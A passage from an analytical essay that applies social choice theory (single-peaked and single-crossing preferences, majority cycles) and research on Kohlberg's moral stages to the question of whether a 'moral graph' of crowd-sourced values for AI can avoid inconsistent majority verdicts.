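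Many people's rankings might fit this order, but there are understandable exceptions. A devout participant could rank "Religious Adherence" first and still trust the girl's own conscience more than advice from older people who may not share her faith. That participant would rank both ends of the line above a value in the middle, like the parent who wants either no computer time or as much as possible.

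Other values don't fall on this line. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that participants agreed it is better to help a confused person engage with the confusion than to help them just follow their intuition. These two values differ in how carefully the girl thinks, which can vary whether or not she has guidance. Once values differ in two respects, Greenberg's result no longer guarantees an unbeaten option under simple majority rule.

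A single line also becomes much more restrictive as values are added. With the 20 values from participants who had had an abortion or considered one, only about one in 4.6 trillion possible rankings fits any given line. Sen's condition is easier to meet because the value that nobody ranks last can differ from one set of three to another, and the sets don't all have to fit one line. But someone then has to check whether each set has such a value.

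### When people leave pairs unranked

Everything so far assumes complete rankings, but nobody in the trial gave one. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, examine a looser condition. They call a set of incomplete judgments "possibly single-peaked" if the gaps can be filled so that every completed ranking fits the same line.

This condition rules out almost nothing when people make few comparisons. A single comparison is consistent with any arrangement of the values along a line, so the condition holds for the three judges who each compared only one pair, even though they produced a cycle in which every verdict was unanimous.

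Cycles can return even when the judgments are nearly complete. Fitzsimmons and Lackner reproduce a five-voter example from Peter Fishburn's work, which carries over to the three values in the abortion scenario, with C as the balancing value.

| Judges | Judgments | C or A? | A or B? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-A-B | C | A | C |
| 2 | B-C-A | C | B | B |
| 2 | A first, B and C unranked | A | A | No verdict |
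| Majority | | C, 3 to 2 | A, 3 to 2 | B, 2 to 1 |

C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C, although nobody ranks C below both of the others. If the last two judges had placed C above B, their rankings would have fitted the line with C in the middle, and C would have beaten B by 3 votes to 2. Because they didn't compare the two, B wins by 2 votes to 1. The same could happen in a moral graph if people who hold A see that C improves on B's concern but answer "not sure", or if they never see B and C paired.

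A stricter majority rule solves this problem by requiring a verdict to have the support of more than half of all the judges, counting those who left the pair unranked. B has only two votes out of five, so it no longer beats C, and the cycle disappears. The rule prevents cycles in any possibly single-peaked set of judgments. Filling in the gaps keeps every judgment already made, so any verdict that more than half of the judges support also holds in the completed rankings, whose majority verdicts contain no cycles.

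The drawback is the number of answers required. With 500 participants, an arrow would need 251 supporters, but the trial collected about 15 to 21 answers for each pair. A smaller panel could meet the requirement if all its members judged every pair in a limited set of values.

Finding a suitable line can also be difficult. Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that deciding whether incomplete judgments are possibly single-peaked is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is always fast. This holds even if one person supplies a complete ranking. But checking a line proposed in advance is quick, since a computer only has to look at four options at a time for each person. A theory that orders values before anyone votes, such as one based on stages of moral development, would therefore be much easier to test.

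## A shared order of moral development: evidence from stage-preference experiments

In the best-known theory of this kind, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg argued that moral reasoning develops through six stages, always in the same order. At Stages 1 and 2, people judge actions by punishment, reward and self-interest. At Stage 3, they consider what the people around them expect, and at Stage 4, they consider what keeps society working. At Stages 5 and 6, they appeal to principles they can use to justify or criticise a society's rules.

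Klingefjord and colleagues describe the moral graph as "a map of moral learning", which shows the values people have lived by and their moves to wiser ones, though they do not rely on Kohlberg's stages. If people mostly learn values in the same order, their judgments of wisdom might be consistent with one another.

### Three ways to share an order

The institute dropped two arrows because participants disputed their direction, so people do not share an order of development in the sense of all ranking every value identically. If they did, majority verdicts would repeat what each person already thinks, leaving no disagreement to reconcile, and interviewing one American would have given the same results as interviewing 500.

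A weaker claim is that people judge only some pairs of values, and that none of their judgments contradicts a single common order. Someone might judge curiosity wiser than discipline but have no opinion about family environment. Under this claim, the majority relation must be acyclic. If we number the values from least to most wise in the common order, A has a higher number than B whenever someone judges A wiser. A majority verdict for A over B requires at least one such person, so each step up a chain of majority verdicts leads to a higher number, and the chain can never return to its start.

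This proof does not depend on how many people judge a pair, or which people. It would therefore hold even though the trial gave different stories to different participants, which can otherwise produce a cycle of unanimous verdicts. The majority relation may still not be transitive, because perhaps nobody compared the two ends of a chain.

A single contrary judgment violates the assumption, but the conclusion still holds if, on every pair, more people follow the common order than contradict it. Meeting this looser condition shows little unless someone states the order before the vote, because any acyclic set of verdicts fits some order that anyone could construct afterward.

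People might also agree about the stages they have been through but fail to appreciate later ones. Suppose each person prefers the highest stage they understand, then the stage below it, and so on down to Stage 1, followed by the stages they don't understand, with the most advanced last. With five stages, someone who understands the first three ranks all five 3-2-1-4-5. Their preference declines on both sides of Stage 3, so the ranking is single-peaked. Everyone else's ranking is also single-peaked along the same order of stages, so by Black's theorem majority verdicts cannot form a cycle.

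### The median and the "forward edge"

Here is how seven such people might rank four stages.

| Highest stage understood | People | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 2 | 1-2-3-4 |
| Stage 2 | 3 | 2-1-3-4 |
| Stage 3 | 1 | 3-2-1-4 |
| Stage 4 | 1 | 4-3-2-1 |

A person prefers the higher of two stages only if they understand it, so the higher stage wins only if most people understand it. Stage 2 beats Stage 1 by 5 votes to 2. Stage 3 loses to both by 5 to 2, and Stage 4 loses to every other stage by 6 to 1. The majority's ranking is 2-1-3-4, the same as the median person's.

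Klingefjord and colleagues want to avoid this kind of result. They reject averaging people's values or picking the median because that would cut off moral learning and select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Rankings with this structure would prevent cycles but also guarantee that the middle wins. The moral graph would look coherent, with arrows running from Stage 4 down to Stage 2.

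The outcome reverses if people abstain whenever they don't understand one of the two stages. Stage 2 then beats Stage 1 by 5 votes to 0, Stage 3 beats Stages 1 and 2 by 2 to 0, and Stage 4 beats all three by 1 to 0. Nobody's judgment contradicts the order of the stages, so the majority relation is acyclic, and the most advanced stage comes first. But its single vote could just as easily come from someone with a confused new idea as from someone with more insight. Requiring support from more than half of all seven people would leave only the arrow from Stage 1 to Stage 2.

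Participants in the trial could answer "not sure". Whether a moral graph ranks values from the middle or the most advanced end of moral development as wisest may therefore depend on how people respond to values they don't understand.

### Early experiments on higher-stage reasoning

In the 1960s, psychologists began to test which moral stages people prefer. *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right* (Nisan and Koriat, 1989) describes a 1969 study by Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg in which people rated arguments from higher stages as better and more convincing. In a 1972 experiment by Turiel and Rothman, Stage 5 arguments influenced children at Stage 4 more than Stage 3 arguments did.

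In another early study, reported in 1973, James Rest asked 47 people to rank the six stages. According to Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, the study produced no clear positive result, which they attribute to the small sample.

They also summarise a 1984 paper by Walker, de Vries and Bichard. Across several experiments, people generally preferred reasoning from above their own stage and rejected reasoning from below it. But they could accurately paraphrase statements only up to one stage above their own. Walker and his co-authors found the same preference in their own study, even after allowing for the difficulty of the language.

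If people can recognise the stage just above the one they use, the median moves up by one stage. Suppose the table shows the stage each person uses, and everyone also understands the next one. Stage 3 now beats Stage 2 by 5 votes to 2, but Stage 4 still loses to Stage 3 by 5 to 2.

People who prefer statements they cannot paraphrase might rank each stage above the one below it, all the way to the top, in which case the median would cause no problem. But they might only be responding to how impressive the statements sound. The same worry applies to the trial's stories.

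### Tests for a peak along the stages

In the late 1970s, Mark Davison developed methods that come close to testing for single-peakedness directly. *Testing a unidimensional, qualitative unfolding model for attitudinal or developmental data* (Davison, 1979) uses a model in which people and statements have positions on one line, and people most prefer the statements nearest to them. Psychologists call this an unfolding model, and its rankings are always single-peaked because they are based on distance.

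*Stage structure in objective moral judgments* (Davison, Robbins and Swanson, 1978) analyzed how 160 students, from junior high school to graduate school, answered Rest's Defining Issues Test. The test presents six moral dilemmas and asks people to rate how much each of 12 statements matters to the decision. Each statement reflects the thinking of a particular stage. An unfolding analysis placed the stages and the students on a single line, with the stages mostly in Kohlberg's order and the students arranged by age. The exception was Stage 2, because some students rated its statements as more important than their own positions on the line would predict.

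Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984) failed to replicate the earlier result in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*. They pointed out that the oldest group in the earlier data consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students of moral philosophy, who might care about moral dilemmas because of their vocation. They gave the test to 234 people in three age groups, with mainly graduate students of education in the oldest group. They found no clear order of stages, and the youngest and oldest groups had almost identical average positions on the line.

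The failure was less complete for the stages than for the people. Hofmann and colleagues followed a later version of Kohlberg's theory that splits Stage 5 into two parts. One of these parts came out at the bottom of the line. The other stages fell in the expected order, although Stage 4 and the other part of Stage 5 were almost level. The researchers thought the problem might lie in the test, not in Kohlberg's theory.

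*Stages of moral judgment development*, a much larger analysis, applies a statistical model to 55,319 sets of answers to the Defining Issues Test. It found that the order of the stages in the data matched Kohlberg's well and was compatible with a single dimension of moral development. Single-peaked rankings along the stages require a shared dimension like this, but it doesn't guarantee a peak, because everyone might rate statements more highly the further along it the statements lie.

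Another possibility, proposed by Boom and Molenaar in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements*, is that people can order the statements below their own stage but treat all those above it alike, neither preferring nor rejecting them. For someone at the highest stage, this model and the unfolding model predict the same ranking, because no stage lies above theirs. Seminarians and moral philosophers are therefore a poor group for telling the two models apart.

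### Sorting statements from simplistic to wise

Boom and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the question people answer when building a moral graph. They gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school pupils a moral dilemma and nine reasons for the same course of action. The reasons came from Kohlberg's scoring manual and represented Stages 1 to 5 and the four steps between them. Participants sorted the reasons from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action. They did this three times, each with a different set of reasons.

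| Group | People | Average age | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order | Order clear up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 23 | 0.59 | Stage 4 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 21 | 0.53 | Stage 4 |
| Russian pupils, grade 10 | 93 | 16 | 0.42 | Stage 3 |
| Russian pupils, grade 8 | 103 | 14 | 0.34 | Stage 3 |

A correlation of 0.59 means a person's order matches Kohlberg's on roughly 70% of pairs, and 0.34 means roughly 60%. So individuals often contradicted the common order. Only 2 of the 749 participants sorted all three sets the same way, although that is a demanding standard because nine statements can be ordered in 362,880 ways.

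The averages were much more regular. No other order of the stages described the data better overall. When Boom and colleagues grouped participants by their scores on a separate test of moral reasoning, each group clearly distinguished the statements up to about its own stage, beyond which the average ranks levelled off. One intermediate step, between Stages 4 and 5, ranked lower than the theory predicts.

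This levelling off matters for the conflict between the median and the forward edge. The averages suggest that people rank statements well above their own stage higher than the simplistic ones, but order them among themselves more or less at random. If people rejected what they didn't understand, these statements would fall to the bottom of their rankings.

Random votes tend to cancel out. Suppose one person in seven can see that Stage 4 is wiser than Stage 3, and everyone else votes at random. Stage 4 then wins 66% of the time with seven voters, 71% with 15 voters, two of whom can see the difference, and more than 99.9% with 500 voters in about the same proportions. A large vote could therefore find the forward edge even if few people understand it, but the 15 to 21 votes that the trial collected on each pair would often be too few.

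Equal average ranks can also come from two groups with opposite opinions. If half the participants consistently ranked Stage 5 above Stage 4 and the other half did the reverse, the averages would look the same as if everyone had guessed. More votes would then only show which group was larger. The psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues have argued that the real situation is close to this, because the difference between Stages 4 and 5 is actually a difference between conservatives and liberals.

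Boom and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out a political explanation for the highest stages, but they reply that it does not easily explain the differences they found between people of different ages and levels of moral reasoning. This is a good reply for the lower stages, where those differences were clearest. The remaining doubt about the highest stages matters for the moral graph, because its designers hope to resolve the disagreement between conservatives and liberals over abortion.

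### Stages are not values cards

All these experiments compare reasons, whereas the moral graph compares values. Nisan and Koriat point out that Kohlberg's scoring manual lists reasons at every stage for both sides of each of his dilemmas. A parent might teach discipline so that the boy avoids punishment, because good parents are expected to, or because society depends on people who keep their commitments. These reasons belong to different stages, but each could support the card "Inspiring Discipline". We therefore could not tell from the order of the stages whether that card ranks above or below "Igniting Curiosity".

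Nisan and Koriat looked for a link between the stage of people's reasons and the actions they choose. They asked 49 Israeli high school pupils which of two actions was right in each of several dilemmas. A month later, the pupils gave the best justification they could for eight decisions, four that matched their own choices and four that went against them. The justifications averaged 336 points when the pupils agreed with the decision and 313 when they disagreed, on a scale where 100 points equal one stage. So the pupils could defend their own choices with slightly more advanced reasons.

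But this did not lead the pupils to rank the choices the same way. In every dilemma, pupils gave more advanced justifications for one action than for the other, whether or not they had chosen it. On average, only 55% of pupils had chosen that action.

Nisan's earlier work suggests why people who reason alike may still disagree. He asked children in Israel to divide rewards with a partner. City children rewarded whoever had produced more, while children from a kibbutz, a community where equality was a central norm, tended to divide them equally. Both groups said rewards should depend on effort. The city children took higher output to mean more effort, while the kibbutz children assumed everyone had tried equally hard.

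Some values cards may still follow an order like that of the stages. Rest described each new stage as transforming the old stage's elements and combining them with new ones into a more differentiated and integrated whole. This resembles a chain of balancing more than a chain of clarifications, because a clarification can drop a concern entirely.

Researchers could test the idea on the cards themselves by writing down an expected order for one context, collecting judgments on every pair, and counting how many contradict that order. They could also ask participants to paraphrase each card, to see whether people reject the cards they cannot explain or just guess.

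### More than one line of development

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in 1982 that his theory treats abstract justice as the goal of moral development and undervalues care for particular people, which she associated more with women. If she is right, people may not all develop along the same line.

One reply is that the expected sex difference does not appear in the test results. Hofmann and colleagues note that the early studies with the Defining Issues Test found none. But equal scores only partly answer the criticism, because a test built on Kohlberg's stages could miss a concern for care in both sexes.

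Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, instead limit the theory's scope. They think it works best for the rules and institutions of a society and concede that it explains less about how people treat one another face to face. The trial's question about a ten-year-old and his homework falls mainly in the second area. They also observe that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while Gilligan's sounded like feminists. This is a reason for caution about any method that relies on interviews, including interviews by a chatbot.

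Even if Gilligan is right, majority verdicts need not form cycles. Suppose everyone agrees on the order of values within each of two lines of development, justice and care, but people disagree about how to rank values from different lines. Any three values must include at least two from the same line, and everyone ranks those two the same way. This prevents a cycle among the three, as it did with the judges who all ranked curiosity above discipline. Longer cycles cannot occur either if an odd number of people rank all the values without ties.

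This protection fails if there is a third line of development. If discipline, curiosity and family environment each belonged to a different line, the three judges in the original example could rank them as they did before, producing the same cycle.

Two lines of development can also produce a cycle when different people judge different pairs. Someone who puts justice first may judge the least developed justice value wiser than the most developed care value, while someone who puts care first may judge the least developed care value wiser than the most developed justice value. If each judges only that one pair, their verdicts and the order everyone accepts within each line together form a cycle.

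According to Rest and colleagues, interviewers have rarely found reasoning at Stages 5 and 6 in the United States or anywhere else. They call this an especially serious problem because Kohlberg defined the whole sequence from the perspective of those stages. Critics such as the anthropologist Richard Shweder have also argued that Kohlberg's theory is culturally biased.

Rest and colleagues reply that interviews demand too much, because people must produce an argument from scratch. In the Defining Issues Test, people only have to recognise a good argument, and they show advanced reasoning more often. Unlike Kohlberg, Rest and colleagues treat similarity between cultures as something to test. They also think a person uses several kinds of reasoning at once and gradually relies more on the advanced ones, rather than moving up one stage at a time. If so, the highest stage a person can appreciate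 may differ between dilemmas, and a line that fits people's rankings in one context may not fit them in another.

### The wisdom gradient

The Meaning Alignment Institute proposes passing credit along chains of arrows as a way to reach values beyond the median. Suppose Alice judges Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty judges Carla's wiser still. Alice then counts as a supporter of Carla's value, although she has never compared it with her own. The institute says that when the arrows contain no cycles, the graph has a clear "wisdom gradient" on which people roughly agree, even when they vote for different values. In other words, it claims that people's partial judgments fit one common order.

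For the seven people in the earlier example, the outcome depends heavily on how far up the gradient each vote passes. Suppose each person starts with a vote for the stage they use, and the designers move every vote up by a fixed number of stages, but never past Stage 4.

| Stages each vote moves up | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 votes | 3 votes | 1 vote | 1 vote |
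| 1 | 0 | 2 votes | 3 votes | 2 votes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 votes | 5 votes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 votes |

The leading stage rises from 2 to 3 and then to 4. The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped to find a setting that makes a model wiser than most users would expect or vote for, while its behaviour still seems grounded in their contributions. It acknowledged that wisdom and democratic legitimacy may conflict here.

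In the example, suppose again that people understand one stage beyond the one they use and reject anything higher. When votes move up by two stages, Stage 4 gets five votes, but three of them come from people at Stage 2, who would vote against it if asked directly. PageRank has no fixed limit on how far votes can move, but its random jumps make support fade gradually along a chain.

Passing votes upwards is easiest to defend if people develop in the same order. Alice would then come to agree with Carla once she had reached Betty's position, so passing her vote to Carla would match her own later judgment. If people develop along different lines, Alice might accept Betty's value and never find Carla's wiser. The institute could check by showing Alice a story about someone who moves from Betty's value to Carla's.

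The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped that participants would often judge a minority's values wiser than the majority's. Its example is a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, whose card other people recognise as wiser than what they would have done. Klingefjord and colleagues later reported that participants could evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". Neither account tests how far beyond their own reasoning people can judge. In the experiments that Walker and his co-authors reviewed, people could accurately restate reasoning only up to one stage above their own.

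## Intermediate preferences: people who weigh the same two concerns differently

People who do not develop in the same order may still recognise the same concerns and differ only in how they weigh them. Someone who cares equally about a person's welfare and her autonomy stands between someone who cares mostly about her welfare and someone who cares mostly about her autonomy. If the other two agree that one value is wiser than another, we expect the person in between to agree too. Economists call preferences with this structure intermediate. Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, studied when such preferences give a group a consistent ranking.

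### Three judges and two concerns

Consider again the Christian girl who asks ChatGPT about an abortion. Suppose three invented values cards score as follows on care for her and respect for her autonomy:

- "Protect Her" (P) scores 9 on care and 1 on autonomy.
- "Talk It Through" (T) scores 6 on both.
- "Her Own Choice" (H) scores 2 on care and 9 on autonomy.

Three judges accept these scores but give care a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with the rest of the weight on autonomy. Each judge multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

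| | Care 0.2, autonomy 0.8 | Care 0.5, autonomy 0.5 | Care 0.8, autonomy 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.0 | 7.2 + 0.2 = 7.4 |
| T | 1.2 + 4.8 = 6.0 | 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0 | 4.8 + 1.2 = 6.0 |
| H | 0.4 + 7.2 = 7.6 | 1.0 + 4.5 = 5.5 | 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4 |
| Ranking | H-T-P | T-H-P | P-T-H |

The first two judges place both T and H above P, and the last two place T above H. Each verdict passes by 2 votes to 1, so the majority's ranking is T-H-P, the same as the middle judge's.

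As the weight on care rises from 0 to 1, T overtakes H at 0.43, P overtakes H at 0.53, and P overtakes T at 0.625. No pair switches back, because the gap between two values' total scores changes at a constant rate as the weight changes. So if we line up any odd number of judges by the weight they give care, then for any pair of values, everyone on at least one side of the middle judge agrees with that judge. Together with the middle judge, they make up more than half the group, so majority votes on each pair produce the middle judge's whole ranking.

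Economists call the one-dimensional version of Grandmont's condition single-crossing. It holds when people can be lined up so that, for each pair of options, the preference between them switches at most once along the line. Paul Rothstein described it in 1990 under the name "order restriction". Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that several earlier conditions either implied single-crossing or were equivalent to it.

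As with the stages of moral development, the middle position wins even if it isn't the wisest. If the wisest weight on care were 0.8, the majority would still follow the middle judge, who gives it 0.5.

The result also requires everyone to judge every pair. If different judges compare different pairs, the verdicts can form a cycle even when the judges of each pair all agree and the judges differ only along a single line.

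### Lining up people instead of values

Black's condition, single-peakedness, orders the options along a line, whereas single-crossing orders the people. A profile can meet either condition without the other.

To see how, we can replace "Talk It Through" with a compromise that scores only 4 on both concerns. Every judge now gives T a total of 4, so the rankings become H-T-P, H-P-T and P-T-H. These rankings can't be single-peaked, because each value comes last in one of them, and in single-peaked rankings only the two options at the ends of the line can come last. But the preferred value in each pair still switches only once as the weight on care rises, and the majority ranking is still the middle judge's, which is now H-P-T. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti, 2009) uses the same pattern of three rankings to distinguish the two conditions.

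A compromise therefore does no harm here even if the middle judge ranks it last. The protection comes from the way the judges differ, however good or bad the compromise is, whereas the earlier argument about balancing values relied on a value that nobody ranked last.

Conversely, single-peaked rankings are not always single-crossing. If people differ along a line, their opinion on each pair of values switches at most once, so their opinions on two pairs divide the line into at most three groups. Two opinions can combine in four ways, so at least one combination must be missing. Elkind and colleagues give an example of four people with single-peaked rankings who between them hold all four.

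Black's condition also guarantees less about the final ranking. For example, three people could rank four options A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A and C-B-A-D. These rankings all satisfy the condition when the options are lined up in the order A, B, C, D, but the majority's ranking is B-C-A-D, which none of the three people holds.

Single-crossing is more restrictive than single-peakedness in another respect, because it allows fewer different rankings. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and the order of each pair can switch only once along the line of people, so at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 rankings can occur. For five options this is 11 of the 120 possible rankings, compared with 16 that are single-peaked on a given line of options.

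### A third concern

Now suppose the girl's faith is also a concern, and each judge cares about only one of the concerns. Three other values, X, Y and Z, score as follows.

| | Care | Autonomy | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ranking by the judge who cares only about this | X-Y-Z | Y-Z-X | Z-X-Y |

Judges who value care and faith rank X above Y, those who value care and autonomy rank Y above Z, and those who value autonomy and faith rank Z above X. The majority verdicts again form Condorcet's cycle.

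Judges who take all three concerns seriously and differ only slightly in emphasis can still produce a cycle. If each gives 40% of the weight to a favourite concern and 30% to each of the others, the first judge's totals are 2.1 for X, 2.0 for Y and 1.9 for Z. That judge still ranks them X-Y-Z, and the other two judges also keep their rankings.

No one could stand between these three judges either, in the way the middle judge did before. Such a person would have to share every judgment on which any two of the judges agree. They would therefore have to rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which is inconsistent.

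### A median in every direction

With three concerns, people can differ in two independent ways, because only the relative weights affect a ranking. We can picture each person as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents someone who cares about only one of the concerns. For any two values, a straight line separates the people who prefer one from the people who prefer the other.

Demange (2011), in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*, explains that Grandmont's theorem requires a "total" median. In the triangle, this is a point such that every straight line through it has at least half the people on each side, counting anyone on the line. Suppose a person at this point ranks X above Y. A line separates the people who prefer X from those who prefer Y, and because the median point is on the X side, at most half the people are on the Y side. So X doesn't lose to Y,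 and the same holds for every other pair. With an odd number of people and no ties, the majority's ranking is the one held at the median point.

Three judges at the corners of the triangle have no such median. Every point inside the triangle or on its edges lies on a line with two judges on one side and at most one on the other. If the point is inside, a line parallel to one of the edges does this.

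A total median exists if four people stand at the corners of a square and a fifth stands at its centre, because every line through the centre has the same number of people on each side. But if one corner person moves slightly sideways, that person and the one in the opposite corner are no longer in line with the centre, so some line through the centre has three people on one side and only one on the other. With five people, no other point can be the median.

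McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, found that a similar balance is necessary when a large population votes over points in a continuous space. An option is unbeaten only if as many people want to move away from it in any range of directions as in the opposite range. Real populations are unlikely to be that symmetrical. But a cycle also requires values in the right positions, so a small set of values may contain no cycle even without a total median.

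A weaker guarantee is possible without exact balance. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which the average person's favourite can't lose to any other option if a win requires a 64% majority. People must be spread smoothly around a common centre, roughly as in a bell curve. Applied to two values at a time, this result means that no 64% majority can contradict the average person's judgment. Verdicts with that much support therefore all fit a single ranking and can't form a cycle. The three judges in the corners don't meet the conditions, and each of their verdicts has 67% support.

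Demange extends the single-crossing result to people who differ in several yes-or-no traits. Suppose everyone ranks K and L above M and N, religious people place K above L while others do the reverse, and parents place M above N while others do the reverse. All four combinations of verdicts occur, so people can't be ordered along a single line, but majority verdicts still can't form a cycle. The group's ranking is that of someone who has the majority's answer on each trait. However, the result requires each pair of values to depend on a single trait, which seems unlikely for many pairs. For example, a judge's religion alone would have to determine whether they consider "Religious Adherence" wiser than "Informed Autonomy", regardless of their other experiences.

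### How many dimensions does moral disagreement have?

Research on moral values gives mixed evidence on whether people who judge wisdom differ along a single dimension. Some psychologists trace most moral judgments to a concern about harm. Moral foundations theory instead distinguishes several concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the debate and concludes that studies often find several dimensions, but that these are correlated.

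Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) explain in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* that moral foundations theory also groups its concerns into two broader orientations. "Individualizing" covers concerns such as care, and "binding" covers concerns such as loyalty. If people differed only in how they balanced these two orientations, they would fall along a line, as the judges of care and autonomy did. If they weighed six foundations independently, they would differ in five ways.

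The questionnaire evidence is inconclusive. In *Moral Foundations and Obesity*, about 250 people rated how relevant various concerns were to their moral judgments and how far they agreed with moral statements. Their scores on loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.68, which supports a broad binding orientation. But a standard method of counting dimensions found seven, and five dimensions explained only 52.1% of the variation in the answers. High correlations can also arise because some people rate every concern highly, which doesn't show how they weigh one concern against another.

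The structure may also vary between cultures. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a five-foundation statistical model failed to converge on a solution in a study of 27 countries. Researchers have since tested a six-foundation version in 19 countries.

Political opinions in the United States seem to have more than one dimension too. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans about political issues and looked for the combinations of answers along which people differed most. The main dimension ran from liberal to conservative, but people varied almost as much along a second one. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main dimension. Most people gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

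People can give mixed answers and still fit on a single line, because opinion can switch at a different point on each issue. Someone in the middle may then be liberal on some issues and conservative on others. But if people divide evenly on two issues and their answers are unrelated, a quarter of them hold each of the four combinations. A line allows only three of these, so it can fit at most 75% of people.

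The strength of the second dimension is less certain, because each person gave a position on only 4 of the 20 issues, and sparse answers can make opinion look less one-dimensional than it is. Suppose a single liberal–conservative outlook gave every two issues a correlation of 0.3, and nothing else linked them. With complete answers, the main dimension would have almost ten times the variance of the next. If each person answered only four questions and the analysis treated the gaps as neutral answers, the main dimension would have only twice the variance of the next.

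What people want from AI also appears to vary along more than one dimension. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among chatbot responses to everyday requests. The responses varied along two dimensions taken from earlier surveys of values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, a substantial proportion of people fell into each of the four combinations of these values.

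Some of that spread could be due to chance. Each participant saw 20 of 60 requests, including about seven on each of these two dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who chose at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle. Zhang and colleagues also chose the two dimensions in advance, so their study doesn't show how many others matter. But they found that people's scores had a single peak around the balanced middle, which is closer to the kind of distribution Caplin and Nalebuff's result requires than three separate camps would be.

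Other work suggests that people judging AI have many concerns but rarely dispute that each one matters. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 raters explained why other people had preferred one chatbot response to another. Twenty-one categories covered more than 90% of the reasons they gave, and fewer may be enough within a single topic. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), everyone who mentioned truthfulness, prudence or humility did so positively, but mentions of human-likeness were 57% positive, 33% negative and 10% mixed.

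These results fit the idea that people share concerns and weigh them differently, though someone who considers humility unimportant has little reason to mention it. But with 21 concerns, people could disagree along far more than one dimension. A single line is most plausible for a few values in one context, where the choice is mainly between two concerns, and much less plausible for all 85 values in the moral graph.

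### What a test on moral graph data would need

Researchers could test whether people fall along a line by asking the same people to judge every pair among five values in one context, which takes ten judgments per person. Three values would give a much weaker test. Single-crossing allows four of the six possible rankings of three values, so some line would fit at least two-thirds of people whatever they thought. With five values, that guaranteed share falls to 9%.

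The test would be more convincing if the researchers put people in order before looking at their judgments. Economists can often do this with income. In Saporiti's example, if a moderately rich person prefers the higher of two tax rates, anyone poorer should prefer it too, because they gain more from redistribution. For the moral graph, participants could first divide 100 points between care and autonomy. The researchers would then check whether opinion on each pair of values switched only once as the points for care increased. They would also need to repeat some questions, since people often change their answers to moral questions, and each careless answer could look like an extra switch.

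The choice of values also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that when language models wrote four responses to the same everyday request, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average. If a model proposes the pairs of values, as GPT-4 did in the trial, it may leave out a whole dimension of disagreement. The judgments would then appear to fit a line because people weren't asked about that dimension.

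Each participant in the 2023 trial judged only three pairs. If several people judge the same three pairs, their judgments can sometimes show that the people can't be placed on a line. In Condorcet's example, each of the three judges disagrees with both of the others on one pair. The middle person on a line never disagrees with both of the others on any pair, so none of the three can be in the middle. But three judgments per person can't show that a line fits a larger set of values.

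Even the simplest check, looking for all four combinations of verdicts on two pairs, needs at least four people who judged both pairs. The trial's 71 pairs make 2,485 sets of two. With three judgments each, 500 people would provide only 1,500 cases of someone judging both pairs in a set, an average of 0.6 people per set. By comparison, about 235 people answered any given two questions in the survey by Stray and colleagues.

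Some combinations in the trial would have had more judges than others, because the program matched stories to each participant's own card. But people with the same card probably received the same stories, so the overlap would be greatest among people who already shared a value, and they are the least useful group for learning how people with different outlooks are arranged.

Even if researchers assumed in advance that people can be arranged along a line, they would still need more answers from them. *Recognizing and Eliciting Weakly Single Crossing Profiles on Trees* (Dey, 2018) studies a broader form of single-crossing in which people are arranged on a branching tree. Even when researchers already know the tree, the number of comparisons each person must make to reveal everyone's full ranking grows at least in proportion to the number of options. Dey also notes that when rankings are incomplete,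 deciding whether they could be single-crossing is NP-complete, as it is for single-peakedness.

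## Rankings from elections and surveys: why cycles are rare without exact structure

Researchers have too few judgments of wisdom to test for single-peakedness or single-crossing, but they have tested thousands of sets of rankings from elections, surveys and sport. Very few have either structure exactly, yet majority cycles are rare, at least in large electorates. A moral graph might therefore avoid cycles even if judgments of wisdom meet none of the theorems' conditions.

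### How often real rankings have an exact structure

PrefLib, a widely used online library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile in which everyone ranks all the options without ties, according to Elkind and colleagues.

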